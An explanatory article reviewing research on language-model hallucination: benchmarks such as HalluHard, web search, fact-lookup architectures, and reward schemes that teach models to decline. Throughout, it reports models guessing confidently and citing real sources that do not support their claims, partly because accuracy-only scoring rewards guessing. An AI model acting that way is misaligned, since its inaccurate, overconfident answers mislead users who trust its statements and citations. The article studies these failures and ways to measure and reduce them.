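In law, research and medicine, the grading program splits each answer into claims, looks for the cited documents, including PDFs, and checks for two kinds of failure. A claim has a reference failure if the cited source doesn't exist or the citation's details are wrong. It has a content failure if the source doesn't support what the model attributed to it. Either failure makes the claim a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that are hallucinated. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of these fields and checked at most five claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per model per field.

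Code rarely comes with citations, so the grader looks for references to things that don't exist, such as a software package or a function in a real package. A response with even one such error counts as a hallucination. The coding rate is therefore a share of responses, while the other three rates are shares of claims, and the published average mixes the two.

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the grader on more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The grader matched their consensus on 97.0 percent of the reference verdicts and 87.9 percent of the content verdicts. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of the content verdicts, so some of these claims are hard to judge. Still, a grader that is wrong on roughly one content verdict in eight could shift a model's rate by several points.

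These rates rest on an unusual definition of hallucination, because HalluHard measures whether claims are faithful to sources that the model chose itself. A correct fact attributed to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination, while a false statement copied accurately from a cited web page should pass. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* wrongly describes the result as models producing "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases", since some of the failed claims may well be true. The distinction between unfaithful and false claims matters most for models without search, which have to write their references from memory.

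### What search changed

Fan and colleagues compared two models with and without web search. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent:

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
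| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut its rate in medicine by almost two-thirds. It didn't help GPT-5.2 Thinking in law or Opus 4.5 in coding, where the rates rose slightly, possibly by chance. HalluHard's website gives a rate of about 30 percent for both models with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

The separate verdicts on references and content show what search fixed. Fan and colleagues published both for the research questions, and subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. Out of 100 claims about research:

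| | Source missing or miscited | Real source, but it doesn't support the claim | Supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

With search, both models largely stopped citing papers that don't exist, but GPT-5.2 Thinking still cited real sources for claims they didn't support about as often as it did without search. This may be the worse problem for readers, because they can catch an invented paper by looking it up but have to read a real one to find out whether it supports the claim.

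Fan and colleagues suggest that the file format causes part of the difficulty. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links their search tools returned, so a model could cite a paper after seeing only its title and perhaps its abstract. Claude also cited many more encyclopedic pages than GPT, which more often retrieved the papers themselves, and Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in content failures. If so, Opus 4.5 did better partly by choosing sources it could read, and a developer could improve GPT-5.2 Thinking's results by giving it a PDF reader, without changing the model.

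Only two models were tested with search, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions about it. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because the grader couldn't open the links that Google's search service returned, and the open models had no built-in search. Without search, larger models did better than smaller ones, with average hallucination rates of 85.1 percent for GPT-5-nano and 71.8 percent for GPT-5.

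All of these models are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 27.2 percent, but on a revised set of questions, so its score can't be read as a small improvement on Opus 4.5's 30.2 percent. Press summaries conflict on whether search helped Claude Fable 5.

### Later turns and longer reasoning

In the fields where models had to cite sources, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later.

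Repeated references probably explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions were different from the opening ones, and a user who asks for more detail pushes the model towards facts that are harder to find. The coding results also suggest that the type of request matters. The rate fell in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to narrower tasks, as users moved from building a program to fixing one function. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same follow-up question after a correct first answer and after a faulty one. Meanwhile, a developer can reasonably have the system check its references before they enter the conversation history, or search again for each question.

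Reasoning before answering helped some model families. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate without search fell from 46.4 percent with no reasoning to 28.8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting, rose to 33.5 percent at the medium setting, and fell to 25.7 percent at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its standard one.

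Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning leads to longer answers with more claims, and so to more chances to be wrong. That can't fully explain a higher error rate per claim, because the rate stays the same if a model makes twice as many claims of equal quality. The additional claims would have to be riskier ones, such as details about lesser-known cases.

Longer answers expose readers to more errors. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on the legal questions barely changed between its lowest and highest settings, but the number of checkable claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the number of hallucinated claims rose from roughly 550 to 650. The true increase is probably larger, because the grader took no more than five claims from any answer.

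### Legal research tools

Some companies that sell legal research software once advertised retrieval as a guarantee against hallucination. Magesh and colleagues, a Stanford-led group, tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which supplied most of HalluHard's legal questions. In 2024 they put just over 200 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Some questions were ordinary legal research or came from bar exams. Others depended on a recent change in the law or contained a false premise, such as that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in a case where she joined the majority.

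The researchers graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so a correct statement of the law with a bad citation counted, as it does in HalluHard. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 percent of all questions, the Westlaw tool on about 33 percent, and GPT-4 without retrieval on 43 percent. Retrieval probably helped, though the products also differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

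Ask Practical Law AI is less reliable than Lexis+ AI, although the two score the same by this measure. It gave incomplete responses, such as refusals, to more than 60 percent of the questions, and more than two in five of its full answers contained a hallucination.

One of the errors shows why retrieval is difficult in law. When asked about the standard that US courts apply to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case on the right subject and contains that test, so a search that ranks passages by similarity won't reliably rank it below the decision that overruled it. A legal tool therefore needs a record of which decisions still stand, and a rule that gives this record priority over the text of the older case.

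These figures describe products as they were in 2024 and shouldn't guide a purchase now. HalluHard is newer and reuses many of the questions, but it tested general-purpose assistants and counted claims instead of responses, so it doesn't show whether the specialized tools have improved. Its rates of 33.0 and 35.6 percent with web search show that legal questions remained hard even for much stronger models than GPT-4.

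### Where retrieval helps most and least

Retrieval helps most when one document states the answer outright and the model is unlikely to have memorized it. SimpleQA consists of such questions, and even the older GPT-4o Search Preview scored 90 percent on it. The benefit is greatest for models that recall little. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 percent on the FACTS benchmark's questions from memory and 73.2 percent on those with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 and 83.8 percent. The two parts use different tasks, so the differences are only a rough measure of what search adds. A fact memory built into the model could also supply such answers, but a search index is easier to correct when facts change.

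Retrieval helps less when an answer needs several documents or a close reading of one. Most HalluHard questions are like this, and the models' remaining errors on them were mainly about what the sources contain. Checking each claim against the cited page in a separate step could catch many of these errors, but it requires fetching and reading the page again.

Retrieval may not help with questions of inference, where a model can have the relevant facts in its input and still draw the wrong conclusion. GPT-5.5 did this when it made wrong predictions in HalluWorld's grids, as did DeepSeek-V3 when it miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

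Web search can answer some software questions but not others. A package's documentation records which functions it contains, and search halved GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of errors about them in HalluHard. What a particular program will do on a particular machine depends on files and settings that no web page describes. An agent can find out by listing the files or running the program, but a web search would at best describe how such programs usually behave.

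Even a perfect search can't find Kalai's birthday if it appears on no page the system can reach. The only good answer then is that the system couldn't find the date. Retrieval can make that answer easier to justify, since the system can report where it looked, but the model may still guess instead.

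## Changing the model itself: separate fact memories and alternatives to next-word generation

A model given a page with Adam Kalai's birthday may still write the date it would have given without the page, because the page doesn't change its weights. Some researchers have therefore changed the network so that it keeps facts in a separate store and looks them up as it writes. Others blame writing one token at a time and want to replace that method. Separate stores have reduced false claims in small models, but most published results on them don't measure false claims.

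### Why facts in the weights are hard to change

A database keeps a birthday in one row, where someone can read, correct or delete it, but a language model has no such row. *ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng et al., 2025) cites research that locates most factual knowledge in a Transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Each fact there depends on many weights that also help store other facts, so an engineer who adjusts them to correct one birthday may disturb those too.

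*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence about Napoleon's birth to show which facts belong outside a model's weights. The weights suit general knowledge, such as the fact that a person has a mother and a place of birth, because it applies to countless sentences. Napoleon's birth date, 15 August 1769, applies only to him, and a model has to see it many times to remember it reliably. Such a fact is also hard to remove later. Zhao and colleagues tested NPO, a leading method of training a model to forget chosen facts, and found that it also lowered the model's general performance.

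### Nearest-neighbour models and their successors

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, dates from 2020 and adds a store to an existing model without retraining it. To build the store, software runs the model over a large collection of text. At each token it saves a vector that summarizes the text so far, together with the token that comes next. Later, when the model is writing, the software finds the k saved vectors closest to the current one. It turns their next tokens into a probability distribution, with more weight for closer neighbours, and mixes this with the model's own:

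p(next token) = λ × p_kNN(next token) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(next token)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the store influences the prediction. The store holds continuations of text, not facts. After "Adam Kalai was born on", the closest saved passages may be about other people, and the store would then favour their birthdays. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the store for a collection of 5 billion tokens needs about 40 terabytes.

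RETRO, from 2022, retrieves whole passages that resemble the text so far and feeds them directly into the network's internal layers through cross-attention. Because the network trains with retrieved passages, it can learn to use them, but its weights still store facts too.

Wei and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour store with a network of 1 billion weights. They trained it to take the main model's internal vector and predict the distribution that a nearest-neighbour search would have returned. The network takes up about 4 gigabytes and needs no search. When they added it to Mistral-7B, the average score on five question-answering benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 36.1 percent, compared with 32.6 for kNN-LM and 33.4 for RAG. The drawback is that the facts are stored in weights again, so people can't read or edit them directly.

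Wei and colleagues also report "reducing hallucinations by up to 10 points", which is misleading. The figure comes from HaluEval, where the model judges whether a text contains a hallucination. Its accuracy on the question-answering part rose from 54.0 to 64.1 percent, and guessing would score about 50. The model became better at spotting hallucinations, which doesn't show that it writes fewer. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, its score rose only from 32.1 to 32.5 percent.

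Researchers often evaluate memory designs by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability. An experiment in Bochkov's *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) shows why lower perplexity is poor evidence of fewer hallucinations. Bochkov measured the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answer's tokens, which falls along with perplexity. It was 7.25 without any stored evidence, 6.69 with retrieved evidence and 6.77 with the wrong evidence. The wrong evidence therefore produced about 86 percent of the improvement seen with retrieved evidence. The system ranked the right block of memory first about 97.7 percent of the time, yet none of its answers exactly matched the correct one.

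### Models that look facts up as they write

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to consult a database instead of memorizing specific facts. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark up a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. The markup produced 54.6 million database entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value (such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769), and put a lookup call before each value in the training text. During pretraining, the model learns to write the call, but the training loss skips the value, so training doesn't reward memorizing it.

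When the trained model reaches a birthday in a biography, it writes a query that names the person and the relation. Software finds the closest entry, rejects it if the similarity is below 0.6, and otherwise inserts its value into the text. The model then continues writing.

There is direct evidence that this design reduces false claims. The researchers had their models write biographies and scored them with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and measures the share that a trusted source supports. A model with 382 million weights scored 14.0 percent when trained without lookups and 31.9 percent when trained with them. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0 percent. But both versions of the small model stated about 33 facts per biography, so unsupported facts fell only from roughly 27 to 23.

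Zhao and colleagues also compared lookups with RAG, using a model with 355 million weights. Lookups scored higher on biographies (23.9 against 20.1 percent), while RAG scored higher on completing short factual statements (75.8 against 58.7 percent). The comparison may be unfair to RAG, because the scores listed for its underlying model match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on different data.

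A database of entities, relations and values can't easily hold facts that don't fit that form. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, store short pieces of text copied from documents instead, up to 2.2 billion of them. Their model doesn't write out a query. It produces a marker, and software uses the model's internal vector at that point to find the closest entry. Training has two objectives:

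L = L_text + 0.25 × L_lookup

L_text is the usual next-token loss without the stored facts. L_lookup is lower when the vector at a marker is close to the vector of a written question that the fact answers and far from the vectors of other questions.

This model, which has 360 million weights, scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 1.3 for a model trained on the same text without lookups. It scored only 0.5 with lookups disabled, so the improvement came from the database. Feldman and colleagues point out that 21.7 is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the public leaderboard, but that leaderboard measures recall from memory, while their model consults a database. A fairer comparison is with models that can search, such as GPT-4o Search Preview, which scored 90 percent on the original SimpleQA.

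Most of the model's remaining errors on PopQA, a test about lesser-known subjects, came from retrieving the wrong entry, and it rarely misused a correct one. It also failed to look things up when it should have, since forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Search assistants have the same weaknesses.

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, taught existing Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to query YAGO, a general database of 109 million facts. Each of 99 relations has its own token, so the model can't ask for a relation that doesn't exist. The table gives FActScore results in percent for all three designs:

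| Model | Without the lookup design | With lookups | With lookups disabled or failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Crespin and colleagues, 0.6 billion | 22.8 | 53.0 | 23.2 |
| Crespin and colleagues, 8 billion | 26.4 | 57.3 | 35.9 |

The scores can be compared within a row but not between papers, partly because Crespin and colleagues tested biographies of only 100 people. Their prompts also included a short description of the person. Without it, the smallest model scored only 24.5 percent, so lookups alone did little to improve its biographies. Crespin and colleagues think the model needs the description to choose useful lookups.

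They write that their design outperforms the simpler method of putting the database's facts about the person into the prompt. It did on short questions, where the smallest model scored 78.6 percent with lookups and 54.5 percent with the simpler method. On biographies, though, lookups scored slightly lower at three of the four model sizes.

Lookups have a clearer advantage when facts change. Crespin and colleagues replaced the facts about 400 entities with those of other entities, so that Paris might receive London's population, and asked models for the new values. Ordinary models needed hundreds of steps of further training to learn them. A 4-billion-weight model with lookups answered 96.1 percent of questions correctly as soon as the researchers replaced the database. With the new facts in its prompt instead, the model answered 87.3 percent correctly, and only 77.8 percent for the most popular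 entities, where its memory was probably strongest. Lookups also make facts easy to delete. When Zhao and colleagues removed database entries, their model forgot the chosen facts without losing general ability.

Easy editing doesn't prevent false answers about facts missing from the database. When a lookup fails, the models of Crespin and colleagues answer from their weights. The weights are unlikely to contain an obscure researcher's birthday either, so the model may guess. A developer could instead make the system report that it has no date, but it would then lose some correct answers the weights could have supplied.

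Turning ordinary speech into a query is also difficult. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) added a removable memory to a model with 4 billion weights. The system retrieved the right fact in 94.4 percent of 54 plainly worded cases, but in only 19.4 percent of 36 cases with filler words, omissions or implied subjects. One obstacle was that the model's internal vectors for "wife" and "brother" were almost identical, so a search for one could easily return the other. The test was small, but real users often add filler and leave things out or implied.

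### Memory inside the network

Yu and colleagues built a bank of readable facts into the network. It has a million slots of up to 16 tokens each, and every layer can read from it. Comparing a query with a million keys would be slow, so each key combines two halves, each chosen from 1,000 options. About 2,000 comparisons are then enough to find a few candidates, and a closer comparison selects one. By default, a fifth of the slots hold verified facts that training can't change, and training fills the rest.

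With 100,000 training examples, the bank raised accuracy at completing a fact from 56.8 to 80.9 percent. This mainly shows that the network can read its bank. The test questions came from the fixed facts, which the training examples left out, so the ordinary Transformer had little chance to learn them. Accuracy at judging whether a statement is true, which is closer to a test of hallucination, rose only from 88.9 to 89.8 percent.

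Engram, a design from DeepSeek, has reached a large released model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works. Software takes the last few tokens, merges variants such as capitalized and lower-case spellings, and applies a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the sequence into a row number in a table. Each row holds a vector learned in training. Different phrases can share a row, so Engram looks up each phrase in several tables with different formulas. A gate then decides how much the result should count:

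α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the model's current internal vector, k is a vector computed from the retrieved rows, and d is the number of entries in each. Engram normalizes both vectors first. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the retrieved information by α and adds it to its internal state, so a phrase that doesn't fit the context has little effect.

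The rows contain numbers, not statements that an engineer could read or correct. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gate tends to open for fixed phrases and for names that span several tokens. Engram might therefore help a model recognize "Adam Tauman Kalai" as one name, but that is different from knowing his birthday. It could even encourage the kind of false answer that Anthropic traced to a model recognizing a name but knowing nothing else about the person. Testing for this would require counting wrong answers and refusals separately.

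Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-weight model that used Engram with one of equal size and compute that didn't. Engram raised the score by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains in reasoning to the early layers, which no longer have to reconstruct common phrases. These are useful improvements in accuracy, but the tests don't measure how often the model makes false claims.

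*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion weights in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables. Before post-training, the model scored 42.3 percent on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 30.1 for its predecessor, V4-Flash, and 55.2 for the larger V4-Pro. Engram may have contributed to the improvement over V4-Flash, but DeepSeek also almost doubled the size of the main network and changed the training data. The score counts only correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals.

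Meta's memory layers also store learned vectors, but look them up using the model's internal state rather than its last few tokens. Feldman and colleagues note that such memories can improve factuality, but people can't directly inspect or edit them. So the design in a large released model lacks the readable facts that make databases attractive. The lookup designs with direct evidence of fewer false claims used models of at most 8 billion weights.

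### LeCun's compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who long led AI research at Meta, argues that writing one token at a time is itself the problem. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that a text of n tokens stays correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 percent chance of error, a 100-token text stays correct 37 percent of the time, and a 500-token text less than 1 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that every token has the same independent risk and that the model can never recover from an error.

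Errors are not independent in practice. They are concentrated in fewer texts, because models know some subjects much better than others and because one bad token leads to more, which is called snowballing. Suppose a model makes no errors in nine texts out of ten and gets 10 percent of the tokens wrong in the tenth, which is about somebody obscure. The average error rate is still 1 percent per token, but about 90 percent of 100-token texts are free of errors.

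Models can also recover. Let r be the probability, at each token, that a model that has gone wrong gets back on course. If pₙ is the probability of being on course after n tokens, then

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e) × pₙ + r × (1 − pₙ)

As the text gets longer, the probability that the model is on course approaches r/(e + r), which is about 91 percent when e = 0.01 and r = 0.1.

Reasoning models give some evidence of this. Reasoning made DeepSeek-R1 better at counting letters and the models that Calderon and colleagues tested better at recalling facts. If errors only accumulated, the extra tokens should have made them worse. Reasoning doesn't always help, though, as some HalluWorld results showed.

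Recovery helps the reader only if the model corrects the error before showing its answer, for example in a private draft. If it states a wrong birthday and contradicts it two sentences later, it has still made a false claim.

LeCun is right that longer answers offer more opportunities for error. But this applies to any person or model that makes many claims, whether in order or all at once, so it isn't a good reason to blame token-by-token generation in particular.

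### Diffusion, energy-based and world models

A diffusion language model typically starts with blanks and fills in many of them at once, over several rounds. It can use later words to choose earlier ones, and some versions can revise words they have already chosen. This should make some early mistakes easier to repair, but filling in several blanks at once can also introduce new ones. If the model fills in a day and a month in the same round, it might take "31" from one likely date and "June" from another, and write 31 June, which doesn't exist.

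LeCun favours energy-based models and world models. An energy-based model gives each candidate answer a score, called its energy, for how badly it fits the question, and software searches for the answer with the lowest score. A world model predicts how a situation will change after an action, so a system can test a plan before carrying it out. A good world model might help a system answer HalluWorld's causal questions.

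None of these designs supplies a fact that is missing from the training data. The rare-fact bound also applies to a calibrated diffusion model, because it doesn't depend on the order a model writes words in. An energy-based model could decline to answer when energies are nearly equal, but a next-token model can do the same when probabilities are nearly equal.

A convincing test of a diffusion or energy-based model would compare it with a next-token model of the same size, trained on the same text. Researchers would count the false claims each model makes when both answer the same share of questions. A world model needs a different test, such as checking whether an agent tries to click nonexistent buttons less often when it uses the model.

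## Getting a model to decline when it does not know

A model cannot learn a birthday that nobody recorded, however its network is changed, so the best it can do with such questions is decline to answer. Developers already train models to write "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that models write it too rarely because developers compare them by accuracy, which rewards guessing.

### Why guessing wins

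When a test scores only accuracy, a guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better no matter how small q is. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds even when the test-taker is unsure which answers the grader will accept. As long as the grader accepts some answer and never accepts "I don't know", at least one guess has a chance of earning the point.

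"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model to rate replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details.

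Adding a hallucination benchmark to the list doesn't remove this incentive, because making a model more cautious may raise its score on that test but lower it on the other ten. Measuring calibration isn't enough either, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

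q − L × (1 − q)

This is above zero only when q is greater than t = L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score for three levels of confidence:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80 percent sure should answer when the penalty L is 1 or 3 and decline when it is 9. A model with no information about a birthday should decline at all three penalties.

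Exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, but students usually know the rule. A model that isn't told the rule has to apply the same caution to every test, so it will guess too often on some and decline too often on others.

To find out which kind of scoring would encourage developers to reduce guessing, Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models. They ran each model with and without the check described earlier, in which it answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. In the table, each cell gives the score without the check and then with it:

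| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. It raises every other score in the table, and it also helped all four models when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. The article lists one of the models as GPT-5, but it may be GPT-5.2, the name given in *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the guide that accompanies the code.

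Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The check reduced this share from 28 to 9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44 to 14 for GPT-5, from 47 to 15 for Grok 4 and from 30 to 20 for Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, but for all four models this drop was smaller than the drop in wrong answers.

The gain in the third column has a different cause. Declining is pointless when wrong answers carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that chooses the better of the two answers. A developer would therefore have to build a system that responds to the stated penalty. Applying the same check regardless of the penalty would still lower accuracy.

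Stating the penalty helped even without the check. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to always guess, so it had been declining questions it could sometimes answer. In almost every case, the models declined more often as the stated threshold rose.

The models still didn't decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them with a score of 0. This is strong evidence that models, at least those from late 2025, were overconfident about obscure facts.

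The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward a developer for adopting the check. It can't show that developers would respond, or that a model trained for such tests would be careful elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. A company that deploys a model could state one for them, since it controls the instructions sent with each question. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach. It adds payoffs and instructions to be truthful and humble to the prompt, and leaves the model unchanged.

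### Training with rewards for declining

Benchmarks influence a model indirectly, through what its developer decides to optimize, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model directly on a score. The model attempts many questions, software grades each attempt, and training makes the better-graded attempts more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models depends only on whether the answer is right, so it encourages guessing, as the benchmarks do.

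*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the same as a penalty of L = 1. The training method samples several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one attempt declines and another is wrong, a reward that counts both as failures does not teach the model to prefer declining. The three-way reward does, making declining more likely next time. If a third attempt is right, the model learns to favour that answer over declining.

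The table shows average results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions. The model declined most of the remaining questions.

| | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

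Rewarding only right answers produced the most accurate model, but that model stopped declining altogether. By comparison, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 43 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5 percent of the time.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding or penalizing the model for declining. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining earns r. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering scores better on average only when q − (1 − q) is greater than r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 percent. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 19.4 to 15.8 percent and right answers from 56.6 to 50.5 percent. These figures look roughly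 as they should, although the researchers call the result excessive abstention. About 63 percent of the answers lost were right, which fits questions the model had a 50 to 75 percent chance of getting right. Declining them is excessive for a quiz, where a wrong answer does little harm, but sensible for someone who considers an error three times as bad as a right answer is good.

A fixed reward builds one level of caution into the model. The alternative is to have the model state its confidence, so that software can compare it with whatever threshold a user needs. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method they call RLCR. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, the reward is

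R = c − (s − c)²

A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence earns a reward of −0.81, and the same answer given with 10 percent confidence earns −0.01. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since the 1950s. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence s equals q, and that maximum is q². Because q² rises with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them, because those earn 0.

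On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, ordinary training for correctness left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. RLCR reduced the gap to 3 points with nearly the same accuracy (62.1 percent, against 63.0 with ordinary training). The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before any. A user who sets a confidence threshold of 90 percent on an unfamiliar subject could still get many more errors than expected. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

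Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training directly on open rubrics. They picked a random threshold for each question, stated it in the prompt and applied the corresponding penalty. The model became more cautious overall but ignored the threshold, so it declined about as often when errors carried no penalty as when they carried a large one. They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the penalties, suitably scaled, over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This gives the same reward formula that Damani and colleagues use.

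This version worked well on mathematics, the only subject used in the training. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers to very hard competition problems with an AUROC of 0.90, up from 0.72. The AUROC also rose on SimpleQA, from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from factual knowledge, and the improvement on SimpleQA gives this some support. But the model got only 5.8 percent of SimpleQA questions right, and its calibration error was still 0.46 because its stated confidence was far too high. That confidence was more useful for ranking answers than for estimating how likely they were to be right.

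*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) explained why training on stated thresholds had failed. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two wrong and two declined attempts, a penalty of L = 1 gives rewards of −1, −1, 0 and 0, which become −1, −1, 1 and 1. A penalty of L = 9 gives rewards of −9, −9, 0 and 0, which also become −1, −1, 1 and 1. Because of the division, the size of the penalty makes a difference only in groups that contain right, wrong and declined attempts together, and those were rare.

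Their method, RLEC, omits the division. Very large penalties then make training unstable, so RLEC also multiplies every reward by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying all the rewards for a question by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering has a higher expected reward than declining. With these changes, one model with 4 billion weights did respond to the prompt. When the stated target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions it declined rose from 19 to 49 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68 to 81 percent.

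Still, 81 percent is short of the prompt's 90 percent target, and obscure facts account for much of the gap. A larger version, with 30 billion weights, came close to its targets when the researchers pooled all the questions. But on SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, the same shortfall as a model trained only for correctness. RLEC made it decline more often, which improved its score after penalties from −0.31 to −0.13. However, its remaining answers were wrong about as often as before, and declining every question would have scored 0.

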